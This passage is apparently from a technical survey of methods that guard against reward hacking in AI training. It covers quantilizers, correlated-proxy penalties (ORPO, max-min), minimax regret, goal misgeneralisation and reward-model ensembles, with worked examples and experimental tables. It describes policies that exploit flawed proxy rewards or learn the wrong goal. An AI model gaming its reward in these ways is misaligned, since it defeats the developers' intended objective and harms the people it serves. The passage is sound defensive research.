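The quantilizer is also the best policy with this guarantee. Suppose the designer knows only that the average cost under the base distribution is at most C, and wants the policy's average cost to be at most C/q. A policy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does will break this limit if all the cost falls on that action. The designer must therefore cap every action at 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer earns the highest average proxy reward under this cap because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows,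 until the total reaches one.

In minimax terms, the set contains every proxy-minus-cost reward whose cost averages at most C under the base distribution. The matching penalty is C times the largest ratio between the policy's probability for an action and the base probability. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

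1 − q/2 − C/q.

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2C). When C is 0.005, the best q is 0.1, which guarantees 0.90. If C is four times as large, the best q doubles and the guarantee falls to 0.80.

Best-of-n sampling can only return one of its n draws, so it makes no response more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with q at 0.01, and its average proxy reward is no higher. A KL limit sets no such cap. In the first row of the table above, the heavy-tailed policy has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but makes the extreme responses 10 million times as likely.

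The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If the base policy causes a disaster one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q at 0.001 could cause one every time. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the designer applies the method separately to each step of a long task, because the ratios for the steps multiply.

A safe q is not necessarily useful, either. Kwa and colleagues study a rule that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, effectively a quantilizer. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error also has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because their high proxy rewards come almost entirely from error. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead rises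 indefinitely.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A quantilizer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to the true reward except that the average cost is small. Developers usually know more, since they would not use a proxy unless it tended to be higher for better behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) assumes this tendency and derives a penalty from it.

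They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, across the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. (From here on, r is this correlation, not a reward.) The proxy and the true reward may differ in any way elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

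Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises

average proxy reward − σ √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. To compute the chi-squared divergence χ², let L be the policy's visit frequency for a situation and action divided by the reference policy's. Then χ² is the reference policy's average of (L − 1)².

Squaring the ratio makes this penalty much more sensitive to rare behaviour than the KL divergence. For the two heavy-tailed policies in the table, √χ² is about 316 and 10,000, rising as the KL divergence falls. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, any error can raise a policy's score relative to the reference policy's by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty can therefore control heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite.

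The penalty also applies to visit frequencies, while the usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each situation. The difference matters in tasks with many steps. A driver who always steers slightly to the left of the reference policy takes very similar actions but soon ends up off the road. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in several environments known for reward hacking. Penalising visit frequencies led to a higher true reward in all of them. Chi-squared often did better than KL and depended less on the weight of the penalty.

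### The worst case over all correlated rewards

ORPO's objective is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, but not the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for the exact worst case over every reward with correlation r. They use Lagrange multipliers, but a decomposition gives the same result more quickly.

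Rescale the proxy P and the true reward R so that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set then has the form

R = rP + √(1 − r²) N,

where N also has average 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The ratio L splits in a similar way. Let g be the policy's average proxy reward, which is its gain over the reference policy. Then

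L = 1 + gP + D,

where D is uncorrelated with P and has variance χ² − g².

The policy's average true reward equals the reference policy's average of L × R. Multiplying out, the terms that survive are rg and √(1 − r²) times the average of D × N. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that average is at least −√(χ² − g²), and it reaches this value when N is the negative of D, rescaled. The true reward therefore improves by at least

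rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

This expression is the worst case, and Liu, Sun and Zheng maximise it. The first term is the proxy gain, scaled down by the correlation. The second subtracts a penalty for every part of the change in behaviour that the proxy gain does not explain.

For example, let the proxy gain be 2 and χ² be 8, so that √(χ² − g²) is also 2. If r is 0.6, the bound is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, and the policy may be worse than the reference. If r is 0.8, the bound is 1.6 − 1.2 = +0.4, and an improvement is certain. The units are standard deviations of the true reward. The bound is positive whenever

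r² + g²/χ² > 1,

which in this example means that r must exceed 0.71.

Dividing ORPO's objective by r gives a similar lower bound on the improvement here, −0.44 at the lower correlation and +0.38 at the higher one. The two methods differ more when the policy changes only in ways that follow the proxy. If χ² were 4 instead of 8, the exact bound at r = 0.6 would be 1.2, compared with 0.67 for ORPO.

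The formula also shows that the safest policies multiply each reference frequency by 1 + gP. D is then zero and the guaranteed improvement is rg, which is positive for any positive correlation. The multipliers cannot be negative, so if the lowest proxy score is two standard deviations below average, g can be at most 0.5.

Policies trained with a KL penalty use exponential multipliers instead, and lose the guarantee quickly. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference policy and the correlation r is 0.8. The guaranteed improvement peaks at about 0.34 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.29, and falls below zero at about 0.9. The ordinary PPO policy with a KL penalty in Xu and colleagues' experiment had a divergence of 9.2, where the bound is about −5,900 standard deviations. The actual result would almost certainly be far better, but a correlation of 0.8 cannot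 guarantee it.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation constrains the true reward only for actions the reference policy sometimes takes. If the new policy takes even one action that the reference policy never takes in the same situation, the adversary can assign that action an arbitrarily low reward without changing the correlation. The worst-case reward then has no lower limit, so the improvement bound assumes that the new policy never takes such an action.

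A language model assigns every possible response a nonzero probability, so the worst case is technically finite. But for a response that the reference policy almost never produces, the ratio L can be so large that the bound is useless.

For tasks with continuous situations, developers also have to estimate L. Both methods train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and calculate the ratio from its output. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original ORPO code barely trained the discriminator. In the traffic task described below, its loss stayed at about 1.4, which is what guessing would give. Training it properly raised the total time from about 5 hours to 10 in that task, and from 7 hours to 37 in another. Proper training also made the policy visit unfamiliar situations less often.

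### Five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with ORPO in five simulated tasks. In each one, training used only the proxy reward.

| Task | What the AI does | How the proxy differs from the true reward | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Controls cars that merge into human traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | 0.3 |
| Pandemic | Chooses lockdown levels | Leaves out political cost | 0.7 |
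| Glucose | Gives insulin to a simulated patient | Counts the patient's costs instead of health risk | 0.9 |
| Tomato | Waters plants on a grid | Adds a large bonus for reaching a sprinkler | 0.4 |
| Language model | Answers prompts | Uses a reward model with 70 million parameters instead of 8 billion | 0.4 |

The next table gives each policy's true reward and then its worst-case reward. Both use a scale on which the reference policy scores zero. The worst case excludes situations that the reference policy never visits.

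| Task | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 / −19,600 | 10.3 / −13,500 | 12.7 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 / −5,310,000 | 1.2 / −4,460,000 | 1.3 / −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 / −27.5 | 6,300 / −8.8 | 6,300 / −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 / −1.5 | 4.0 / −1.1 | 4.6 / −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 / −1.8 | not applicable | 5.4 / −0.1 |

The max-min policy has a much better worst case than ORPO in most tasks, but its true reward is lower in three of them, including the language model task. In Pandemic, it avoids the reward hacking that occurs with ORPO.

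However, every worst-case figure in the table is negative, whereas keeping the reference policy would give a worst case of zero. A true solution of the max-min problem would do at least that well. The algorithm therefore improved on ORPO without finding the optimum, perhaps because the estimates of L are imprecise or because training stopped at a local solution. The results are evidence that the objective is a useful training signal, but they do not show that the trained policies are safe in the worst case.

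Tomato is small enough to count each policy's visits to situations that the reference policy never reached. The max-min policy made the fewest, about 1 in 100,000, compared with 3 in 100,000 for ORPO with the better discriminator. Liu, Sun and Zheng, who made the count, argue that this makes max-min more robust, because those visits could be arbitrarily bad. But ORPO has the better worst case everywhere else, so max-min has the better overall worst case only if an unfamiliar situation can have a reward below about −13,500.

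In the language-model task, they also tried averaging five reward models. The resulting policy had the highest proxy reward but the smallest gain in true reward, at 0.15 points on the raw scale, compared with 0.35 for max-min and 0.54 for ORPO.

### When the features are known

The set of all rewards with a given correlation includes many that no person would hold. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore also tried a smaller set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In Traffic, these features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This linear version has no complete formula for the worst case, but the adversary's problem reduces to finding three numbers, which standard software can do at every training step.

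The smaller set allows a better guarantee if it contains the true reward. The table gives worst-case rewards over weighted sums of the proxy's features, then over weighted sums of the true reward's features. The linear version was trained without some of the true reward's features.

| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
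|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the features it was given, the linear version is the only one with a positive worst case, so it beats the reference policy for every reward in the smaller set. With the true features, this guarantee no longer holds in either task. In Traffic, the linear version also does worse than ordinary max-min, which did not use the feature list and does no worse when the list changes.

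The worst-case weights can also reveal weaknesses in a policy. In Pandemic, when political cost is among the features, it gets a large weight for ORPO and for the linear version but none for ordinary max-min. A designer would see from this that the ORPO and linear policies may be causing political harm, but only if someone had thought to list political cost as a feature.

### Choosing the correlation

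The results depend heavily on r, which developers don't normally know. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies for nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and selected one for each task based mainly on worst-case reward. Unlike ORPO's own selection method, this doesn't require the true reward.

Training with the wrong value can be worse than not training at all. In the four tasks with results for all nine values, the max-min policy had a higher true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of 36 cases. In Traffic, it did so only at 0.3 and 0.4. The max-min policy beat the reference policy at every selected value, so the selection method worked in these tasks.

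The method has a flaw, though, because worst-case rewards for different values of r are minimums over different sets. A higher r permits less disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, so a policy with a positive proxy gain gets a better worst-case score at a higher r even if its behaviour is the same. The selected Traffic policy has a worst case of −2,795 if r is 0.1 and −22 if r is 0.9. In Tomato, the policy for r = 0.2 scored better than the selected policy for r = 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37), but it visited unfamiliar situations about 200 times as often.

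A more direct approach is to measure the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, for instance by asking experts, and calculate its correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using the standard confidence interval for a correlation and planning for its lower end. With 100 independent measurements and an estimate of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. In the earlier example with a proxy gain of 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.4 at the estimate but only 0.04 at the lower end. More measurements would narrow the interval, but because they would all come from the reference policy's behaviour, they could not show whether the proxy still tracks the true reward in situations that only the new policy reaches.

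## Worst-case regret

A penalty for leaving the reference policy compares every new policy with that one fixed alternative. Minimax regret compares it with the best policy for each plausible reward in turn. The regret of a policy π under a reward r is

regret(π, r) = V\*(r) − V(π, r),

where V(π, r) is the policy's expected reward and V\*(r) is the highest expected reward that any available policy gets under r. The designer finds each policy's largest regret over the uncertainty set and chooses the policy for which this is smallest. If that figure is 0.4, no other policy beats the chosen one by more than 0.4 under any reward in the set. The statistician Leonard Savage described the criterion in 1951, though without endorsing it, as Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out.

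Regret counts only what a different choice could have gained, so it differs most from worst-case value when some rewards in the set give every policy a low score. If one plausible reward scores every response 0 or 1 and another scores every response 10 or 20, the policy with the best worst-case value depends on the first alone, even though the choice of policy can change the score by at most 1 point under the first and by up to 10 under the second.

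### The regret of an estimator

Eldar and Merhav, who preferred regret to minimax error, define a linear estimator's regret as its mean squared error minus the smallest error that a linear estimator could reach if the engineer knew the signal's covariance. When the i-th eigenvalue of that covariance lies between l_i and u_i, the estimator with the smallest worst-case regret weights the i-th component by

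(1/λ_i) × [1 − 1/√((1 + λ_i l_i)(1 + λ_i u_i))],

where λ_i again measures how clearly the readings show that component.

The earlier scalar example, with noise variance 1 and signal variance v between 0 and 8, shows where the formula comes from. The error of a gain g, (1 − g)²v + g², exceeds the smallest possible error, v/(1 + v), by

(1 + v) × (g − v/(1 + v))².

The regret is convex in v, so it is largest at one end of the range. It equals g² at v = 0 and 9(g − 8/9)² at v = 8. Raising g from zero increases the first value and reduces the second until they meet at g = 2/3, where both are 0.44. The minimax-error gain of 8/9 has no regret at v = 8, but its regret at v = 0 is 0.79.

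| True signal variance | Regret with gain 8/9 | Regret with gain 2/3 | Error with gain 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The regret gain has a lower error than the minimax-error gain whenever v is below 3.5. It also depends on the lower limit of the range, which the minimax-error gain does not. If the engineer learned that v was at least 7, the regret gain would rise from 0.67 to 0.88. At the top of the range, however, its error is 1.33, which is worse than the error of 1 from not filtering. Its error also exceeds the failure limit of 0.9 considered earlier once v is above 4.1.

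A gain of 2/3 is the ordinary best gain for a signal variance of 2. The estimator's regret at that variance is zero, so Eldar and Merhav's description of the matching covariance as least favourable "in the regret sense" is misleading. The least favourable case is a prior that puts three quarters of the probability on v = 0 and one quarter on v = 8. The average variance under this prior is 2, so no fixed gain does better on average than 2/3.

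This prior also explains why the best regret estimator is not linear, even when the signal and noise are normal. A reading of 6 is very unlikely to be noise alone, so an estimator that suppressed small readings and kept large ones would do better than any fixed gain. Eldar and Merhav prove that the optimal estimator adjusts its gain to the reading in this way. They also show that for narrow ranges, such as a variance between 30 and 50, a linear estimator has almost as little worst-case regret as the best cubic one.

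Eldar and Merhav tested the linear version on ten consecutive samples of a signal whose neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.8. They estimated the covariance from the noisy samples. The plug-in estimator treated this estimate as exact, while the two minimax estimators allowed each eigenvalue a range around its estimated value, set at five standard deviations of the estimated signal power and cut off at zero. Averaged over 1,000 noise draws, the regret estimator had a lower error than the plug-in estimator, especially when the noise was strong or moderate. The minimax-error estimator did worse than the plug-in estimator, and they call it useless in this example.

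Part of the regret estimator's success may come from always assuming less signal than the middle of the range, while the minimax-error estimator assumes the most the range allows. Replacing negative eigenvalues with zero biased the covariance estimate upwards, so any method that assumed less signal would probably have done somewhat better.

In *Minimax Regret Estimation in Linear Models*, Eldar, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski applied the criterion to a fixed unknown signal with limited power. They blurred an image, added noise and tried to recover the original. Relative to the size of the true image, the error was 6.17 for a Wiener filter, 1.00 for the minimax-error estimator and 0.843 for the regret estimator. A blank image would also have an error of 1.00, so the minimax-error estimator recovered essentially nothing. The regret estimator recovered part of the image, but the test covered only one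 image, and both minimax estimators used its exact power.

A difference in error may not be the right measure of loss. In *Robust Linear Estimation Under a Minimax MSE-Ratio Criterion*, Eldar and Merhav (2003) object that a large regret matters little when even the best error is large, and a small one matters a lot when the best error is tiny. They propose minimising the worst-case ratio of the estimator's error to the best error instead. This works badly in the scalar example because the best error at v = 0 is zero, so any positive gain has an infinite ratio there. The criterion therefore selects the estimator that always guesses zero, which has an error of 8 at the other end. Ratios suit rewards even less, because adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio of two policies' values but not their difference.

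### Two rewards without a baseline

In the earlier example, response A scores 1 and B scores 0 under reward one, while A scores 0 and B scores 0.6 under reward two. A policy that gives A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p under reward one and 0.6p under reward two. The worst-case regret is lowest where these are equal, at p = 5/8, and its value there is 0.375. Adding 1 to both scores under reward two doesn't change this result, because the constant cancels when regret is calculated.

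Without the constant, worst-case value gave A with probability 3/8. It favoured B because reward two has the lower maximum and so limits the policy's worst-case value more. Regret favours A because wrongly withholding A loses a full point, while wrongly withholding B loses only 0.6. As with a baseline, the result still depends on the rewards' scale, and doubling reward two lowers the regret policy's probability of A to 5/11.

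Removing the baseline also removes the guarantee that the chosen policy will do at least as well as the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy always gives A. The policy with the best worst-case gain over this baseline also always gives A, but the regret policy gives B three times in eight. If reward one is true, the regret policy scores 0.375 points lower than the reference policy.

The loss can be larger when the set is very wide. Suppose the set contains a reward r and its exact opposite, −r, with scores under r running from 0 to 1. A policy with an average score of a under r has regret 1 − a under r and regret a under −r. The larger of these is smallest when a = 0.5, so every policy with that average minimises worst-case regret, including one that gives the best response half the time and the worst response the other half. A developer with a reference policy that averages 0.9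 under r would do better to keep it unless −r is a serious possibility. Maximising the worst-case gain over the reference policy would lead the developer to keep it, but minimising worst-case regret would not.

### Finding the largest regret

For a fixed policy, the worst-case value is usually easy to calculate. The policy's expected reward is linear in the rewards, so if linear inequalities define the set of possible reward functions, a linear programme finds the minimum.

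Worst-case regret is harder to compute because V\*(r) is the largest of many linear functions, one for each policy. Regret is therefore convex in the reward, and its maximum lies at a corner of the set. A set that gives each of 50 rewards its own upper and lower limit has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. The intractable problems that Wang and colleagues mention are of this kind. They are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

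Worst-case value is also often easier to optimise in tasks with many steps, because a designer can work backwards one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier explain that this does not work for regret, because it would let the adversary choose a different reward function at each step. They instead use visit frequencies and solve the whole task at once by generating constraints. Their method finds the policy with the smallest regret against a short list of rewards. It then finds the reward under which that policy has the largest regret, adds it to the list, and repeats.

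With the two rewards above, the method might start with a policy that always gives A. Its largest regret is 0.6, under reward two, so reward two goes on the list. The best policy for reward two alone always gives B, and its largest regret is 1, under reward one. With both rewards on the list, the solution to the first problem is p = 5/8, with a regret of 0.375. Solving the second problem then shows that no reward gives this policy a larger regret, so it is optimal.

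Regan and Boutilier report that a small number of constraints is usually enough. However, each search for the worst reward takes a lot of computation, because it requires an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of situation and action. They also tried letting these variables take fractional values, which turns the search into a linear programme. This still returns a reward from the set, usually one that is nearly the worst, but it can miss the worst one. The method may then stop too early and underestimate the regret. They accept this because they mainly use regret to decide what to ask the user next.

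### A ball around the fitted reward

A language model has far too many responses for an integer programme. Wang and colleagues avoid the search by choosing a set for which the largest regret has a formula. They begin with every probability distribution over reward functions that lies within a Wasserstein distance δ of the fitted reward. (This distance measures how far the probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.) A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward function, so the set reduces to a ball around the fitted reward. For each prompt, it contains every list of rewards s₁, s₂, ... with

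Σ |s_i − r_i| ≤ δ,

where r_i is the fitted reward of response i. The budget δ limits the total error over all responses to the prompt.

Suppose the adversary adds δ to the reward of response i. Always giving that response becomes better by δ, while a policy that gives it with probability π_i gains only δπ_i. The most harmful choice is to spend the whole budget on one response, the one with the highest r_i − δπ_i, which is a response that scores well and that the policy rarely gives. The result is

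worst-case regret = δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i.

For worst-case value, the adversary does the opposite and subtracts the whole budget from whichever response the policy gives most often:

worst-case value = Σ π_i r_i − δ × max over i of π_i.

The penalty in the second formula does not depend on which response is most common, so it encourages the policy to spread its probability evenly. The next table shows the optimal policies for three responses with fitted rewards of 3, 2 and 0.

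| Budget | Criterion | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Regret | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | Regret | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 6 | Value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues call the regret solution water-filling. It sets a threshold t and gives each response except the best a probability of (r_i − t)/δ if its fitted reward r_i is above t, and zero otherwise. The best response gets the remaining probability. With a budget δ of 2, the threshold is 1.5, so response 2 gets (2 − 1.5)/2, or 0.25, and response 3 gets zero.

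Lowering the threshold by one point lowers the largest r_i − δπ_i by one point, but it also moves a probability of 1/δ from the best response to each of the others above the threshold, which reduces the expected score by (r₁ − r_i)/δ for each. The threshold falls until the total reduction in expected score per point exceeds one point or the best response has no probability to spare. Very small budgets therefore keep all the probability on the highest-scoring response, and very large ones spread it almost evenly over all responses.

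This solution treats each prompt separately. A network whose parameters all prompts share can only approximate it.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the fitted reward ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the value policy's. When the fitted rewards in the table are exactly right, the regret policy scores 2.75 and the value policy 2.5 with a budget of 2, and they score 2.44 and 1.67 with a budget of 6. But a developer who knew that the ranking was correct would always give response 1 and score 3, so the theorem compares how much reward the two policies give up for protection that isn't needed. If response 1 is really worth 1, which is still within a budget of 2, the value policy scores 1.5 and the regret policy 1.25.

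A second theorem bounds the lost reward according to how well the reward model's training data cover the policies. For worst-case value, the bound depends on how often the best policy gives responses that are rare in the data. For regret, it depends on how much the best policy differs from its plausible rivals on such responses. This difference can be small when the policies largely agree, because the responses they share cancel out. If a rival gives entirely different responses, the regret bound is no better than the bound for worst-case value.

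The comparison between the two criteria also depends heavily on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose every response's reward can be wrong by up to 1 point at the same time. Wang and colleagues show that the regret policy is then the same as for a total budget of 2, so it still hedges, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. But the adversary can now cut every policy's value by exactly 1 point, which leaves their ranking unchanged, so the value policy always gives response 1, the response with the highest fitted reward.

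### A bonus in place of a penalty

During training, a developer sees only a few sampled responses to each prompt and cannot calculate a threshold over all possible responses. Wang and colleagues instead use the derivative of the worst-case regret. Minimising the regret this way amounts to ordinary training on the fitted reward plus a bonus of δ for the adversary's current target. In the example with a budget of 2, a policy that always gives response 1 has r_i − δπ_i values of 1, 2 and 0. Response 2 has the highest value, so it gets the bonus. Its reward rises to 4, above response 1's reward of 3, and training moves probability towards it. The values of the first two responses meet at 1.5 when their probabilities reach 0.75 and 0.25.

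The true target may not be among the sampled responses, so the method spreads the bonus across responses. Each response gets δ times a weight proportional to exp((r_i − δπ_i)/τ), where τ is here a temperature that controls how evenly the bonus is spread. The algorithm estimates these weights from the sampled group. It also increases the budget with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away. Training otherwise follows GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. It uses no KL penalty.

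The theory guarantees little about this smoothed version. It can differ from the exact objective by up to τ log n, where τ is the temperature and n is the number of possible responses. With responses of up to 128 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, log n is around 1,500. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 2, so the bound is about 3,000 points of reward.

The bonus makes a response more attractive when it has a high fitted reward and the reference policy rarely gives it. The penalties in earlier sections instead lower the scores of rare responses. The bonus makes sense if the worry is missing a good response, but it worsens the problem if the danger is a rare response that the reward model wrongly scores very highly.

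In the experiments, Wang and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters as the policy, a reward model with 184 million parameters as the proxy, and a larger reward model to supply the gold reward. The two reward models scored the same response higher in 85.7% of 5,000 pairs. Each method ran with five random seeds for 300 updates. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached, the proxy reward at that point and the KL divergence from the initial policy. Both rewards are improvements over the initial policy.

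| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble average minus its variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

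Both regret methods did much better than optimising worst-case value, but the simpler one, which follows the exact formula more closely, did worse than GRPO with no protection. The gain over GRPO therefore depends on sharing out the bonus and letting the budget grow, as well as on the regret criterion. All the methods performed similarly when Wang and colleagues used a proxy that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time.

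The gold reward model influenced almost every part of the experiment except the policy updates. It labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, and its scores helped set the initial budget and the other settings, including through a search over five rates of budget growth and four temperatures. A developer with only human ratings would have to make these choices with less information, and would not know when the gold reward had peaked. The final evaluation also used the gold model's scores, with no human ratings of the responses.

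The low score for worst-case value is also weak evidence against the pessimistic methods described earlier, because those methods maximise the worst-case gain over a baseline rather than the value itself. In the ball, the penalty is δ × max π_i for the value and δ × max |π_i − β_i| for the gain over a baseline policy β. As the budget grows, the first penalty pushes the policy towards giving every response equally often, and the second keeps it close to the baseline. Almost all of a language model's possible responses are nonsense, so giving them all equally often would be a very poor policy.

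### When the situation is uncertain

Regret can also be used in AI training when the designer knows the reward but is unsure which situations the AI will meet. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it earned the same reward in training. Its example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese.

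Suppose the cheese is not in the corner in 1% of training mazes, and a mouse that goes to the corner anyway loses the full reward of 1 in those mazes. Its average loss is 0.01, which ordinary training may be too imprecise to correct. If the cheese is not in the corner in 90% of the mazes it meets later, its average loss rises to 0.9. An adversary that chooses the training mazes to maximise regret picks only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the same behaviour loses 1 in each.

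Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal under any later mix of the situations that the adversary could choose. The proof is short if the agent can see which situation it is in. The best policy then has no regret in any situation, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in each situation, and so at most ε under any mix of them.

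If a mouse is trained to maximise its worst-case value, a single maze with the cheese walled off can stop it from learning anything. Every policy scores zero in that maze, so an adversary who minimises value can always choose it. An adversary who maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it, because no policy could do better there and so its regret is zero.

In simulated grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on randomly sampled situations produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find a minimax policy. The result does not solve the problem of uncertain rewards, because it assumes that the true reward is available in the unusual situations the adversary finds, where a reward model fitted to ratings is least reliable.

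### Options that nobody chooses

An old objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the designer's preference between two others. Suppose a developer must choose among policies with the following values under two plausible rewards.

| Policy | Reward one | Reward two | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
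| Z | 0 | 7 | not available | 5 |

If only X and Y are available, X has the smaller worst-case regret. Adding Z raises the best value under reward two from 3 to 7, which adds 4 to the regret of both X and Y under that reward. The developer now chooses Y instead of X, even though neither has changed and the developer does not use Z.

Worst-case value ranks Y above X whether or not Z is available. Averaging the two rewards always ranks X above Y, and ranks Z highest when it is available. Under both criteria, the ranking of X and Y depends only on their own values.

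Mixing policies removes this reversal. Without Z, the regret-minimising mixture uses X 60% of the time and Y 40%. With Z, it uses X 5/11 of the time and Z 6/11, and never uses Y. But mixing does not remove the problem in general. If a policy that scores −10 under reward one and 4 under reward two replaces Z, the share of X falls from 60% to 40%, even though the best mixture never uses the new policy.

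Someone who cares about avoidable loss can defend the change, because adding Z raises the avoidable loss from choosing X under reward two from 2 points to 6. Regan and Boutilier consider it a strength of regret that it penalises a policy only if another would have done better under the same reward. But the people who use an AI receive the value of the policy the developer chose. If X would serve them better than Y when Z is unavailable, it is hard to explain to them why Y is better when Z is available but the developer rejects it.

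The objection matters more for language models than for filters, because a language model can respond with any string of text. Some strings that no rater has seen may be excellent under some plausible reward, and each one raises the regret of every sensible policy under that reward. In Wang and colleagues' ball, a small budget limits this effect. With fitted rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and a budget of 2, removing the third response changes nothing, because it lies below the threshold. With a budget of 6, removing it raises the probability of response 1 from 0.56 to 0.58.

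A developer can also compare only against policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy, as Wang and colleagues do in part of their theory. This limits how often any rival policy can give a very unusual response, but the regret then depends on the chosen limit. A wider limit admits more rivals, which can change the preferred policy even if the developer would never use any of the added ones.

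## When the true objective lies outside the set

Worst-case value, worst-case gain and worst-case regret all limit what a policy can lose under the rewards in the set, but not under a reward outside it. Most tests of the premise that the true reward lies in the set use ensembles, the most common uncertainty sets in practice. An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same task, whose scores serve as the plausible rewards.

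### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. If R₁ to R₅ are the five scores for a response, the developer can train the policy on

- the mean of the scores,
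- the minimum of the scores, or
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models score one response at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another at 1.5 each. The first response has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. The second has the higher minimum, 1.5 against 1, and the higher score under the variance penalty with λ at 0.5, 1.5 against 0. Using the minimum protects against an overrated response as long as at least one model does not overrate it. For an ensemble, the set contains the truth if this condition holds for every response that training might find.

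Coste and colleagues largely repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles beat the average single model's gold reward by about 30% without the flips and 75% with them. There was no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum or penalised its variance, but there was when they used its mean and the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty still needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered its gold reward.

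Random flips weaken the evidence for the gold reward but do not favour any particular alternative. The experiment therefore shows that ensembles help with noisy and limited data, but it does not test what happens when all the models make the same mistake.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a more varied group of reward models. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

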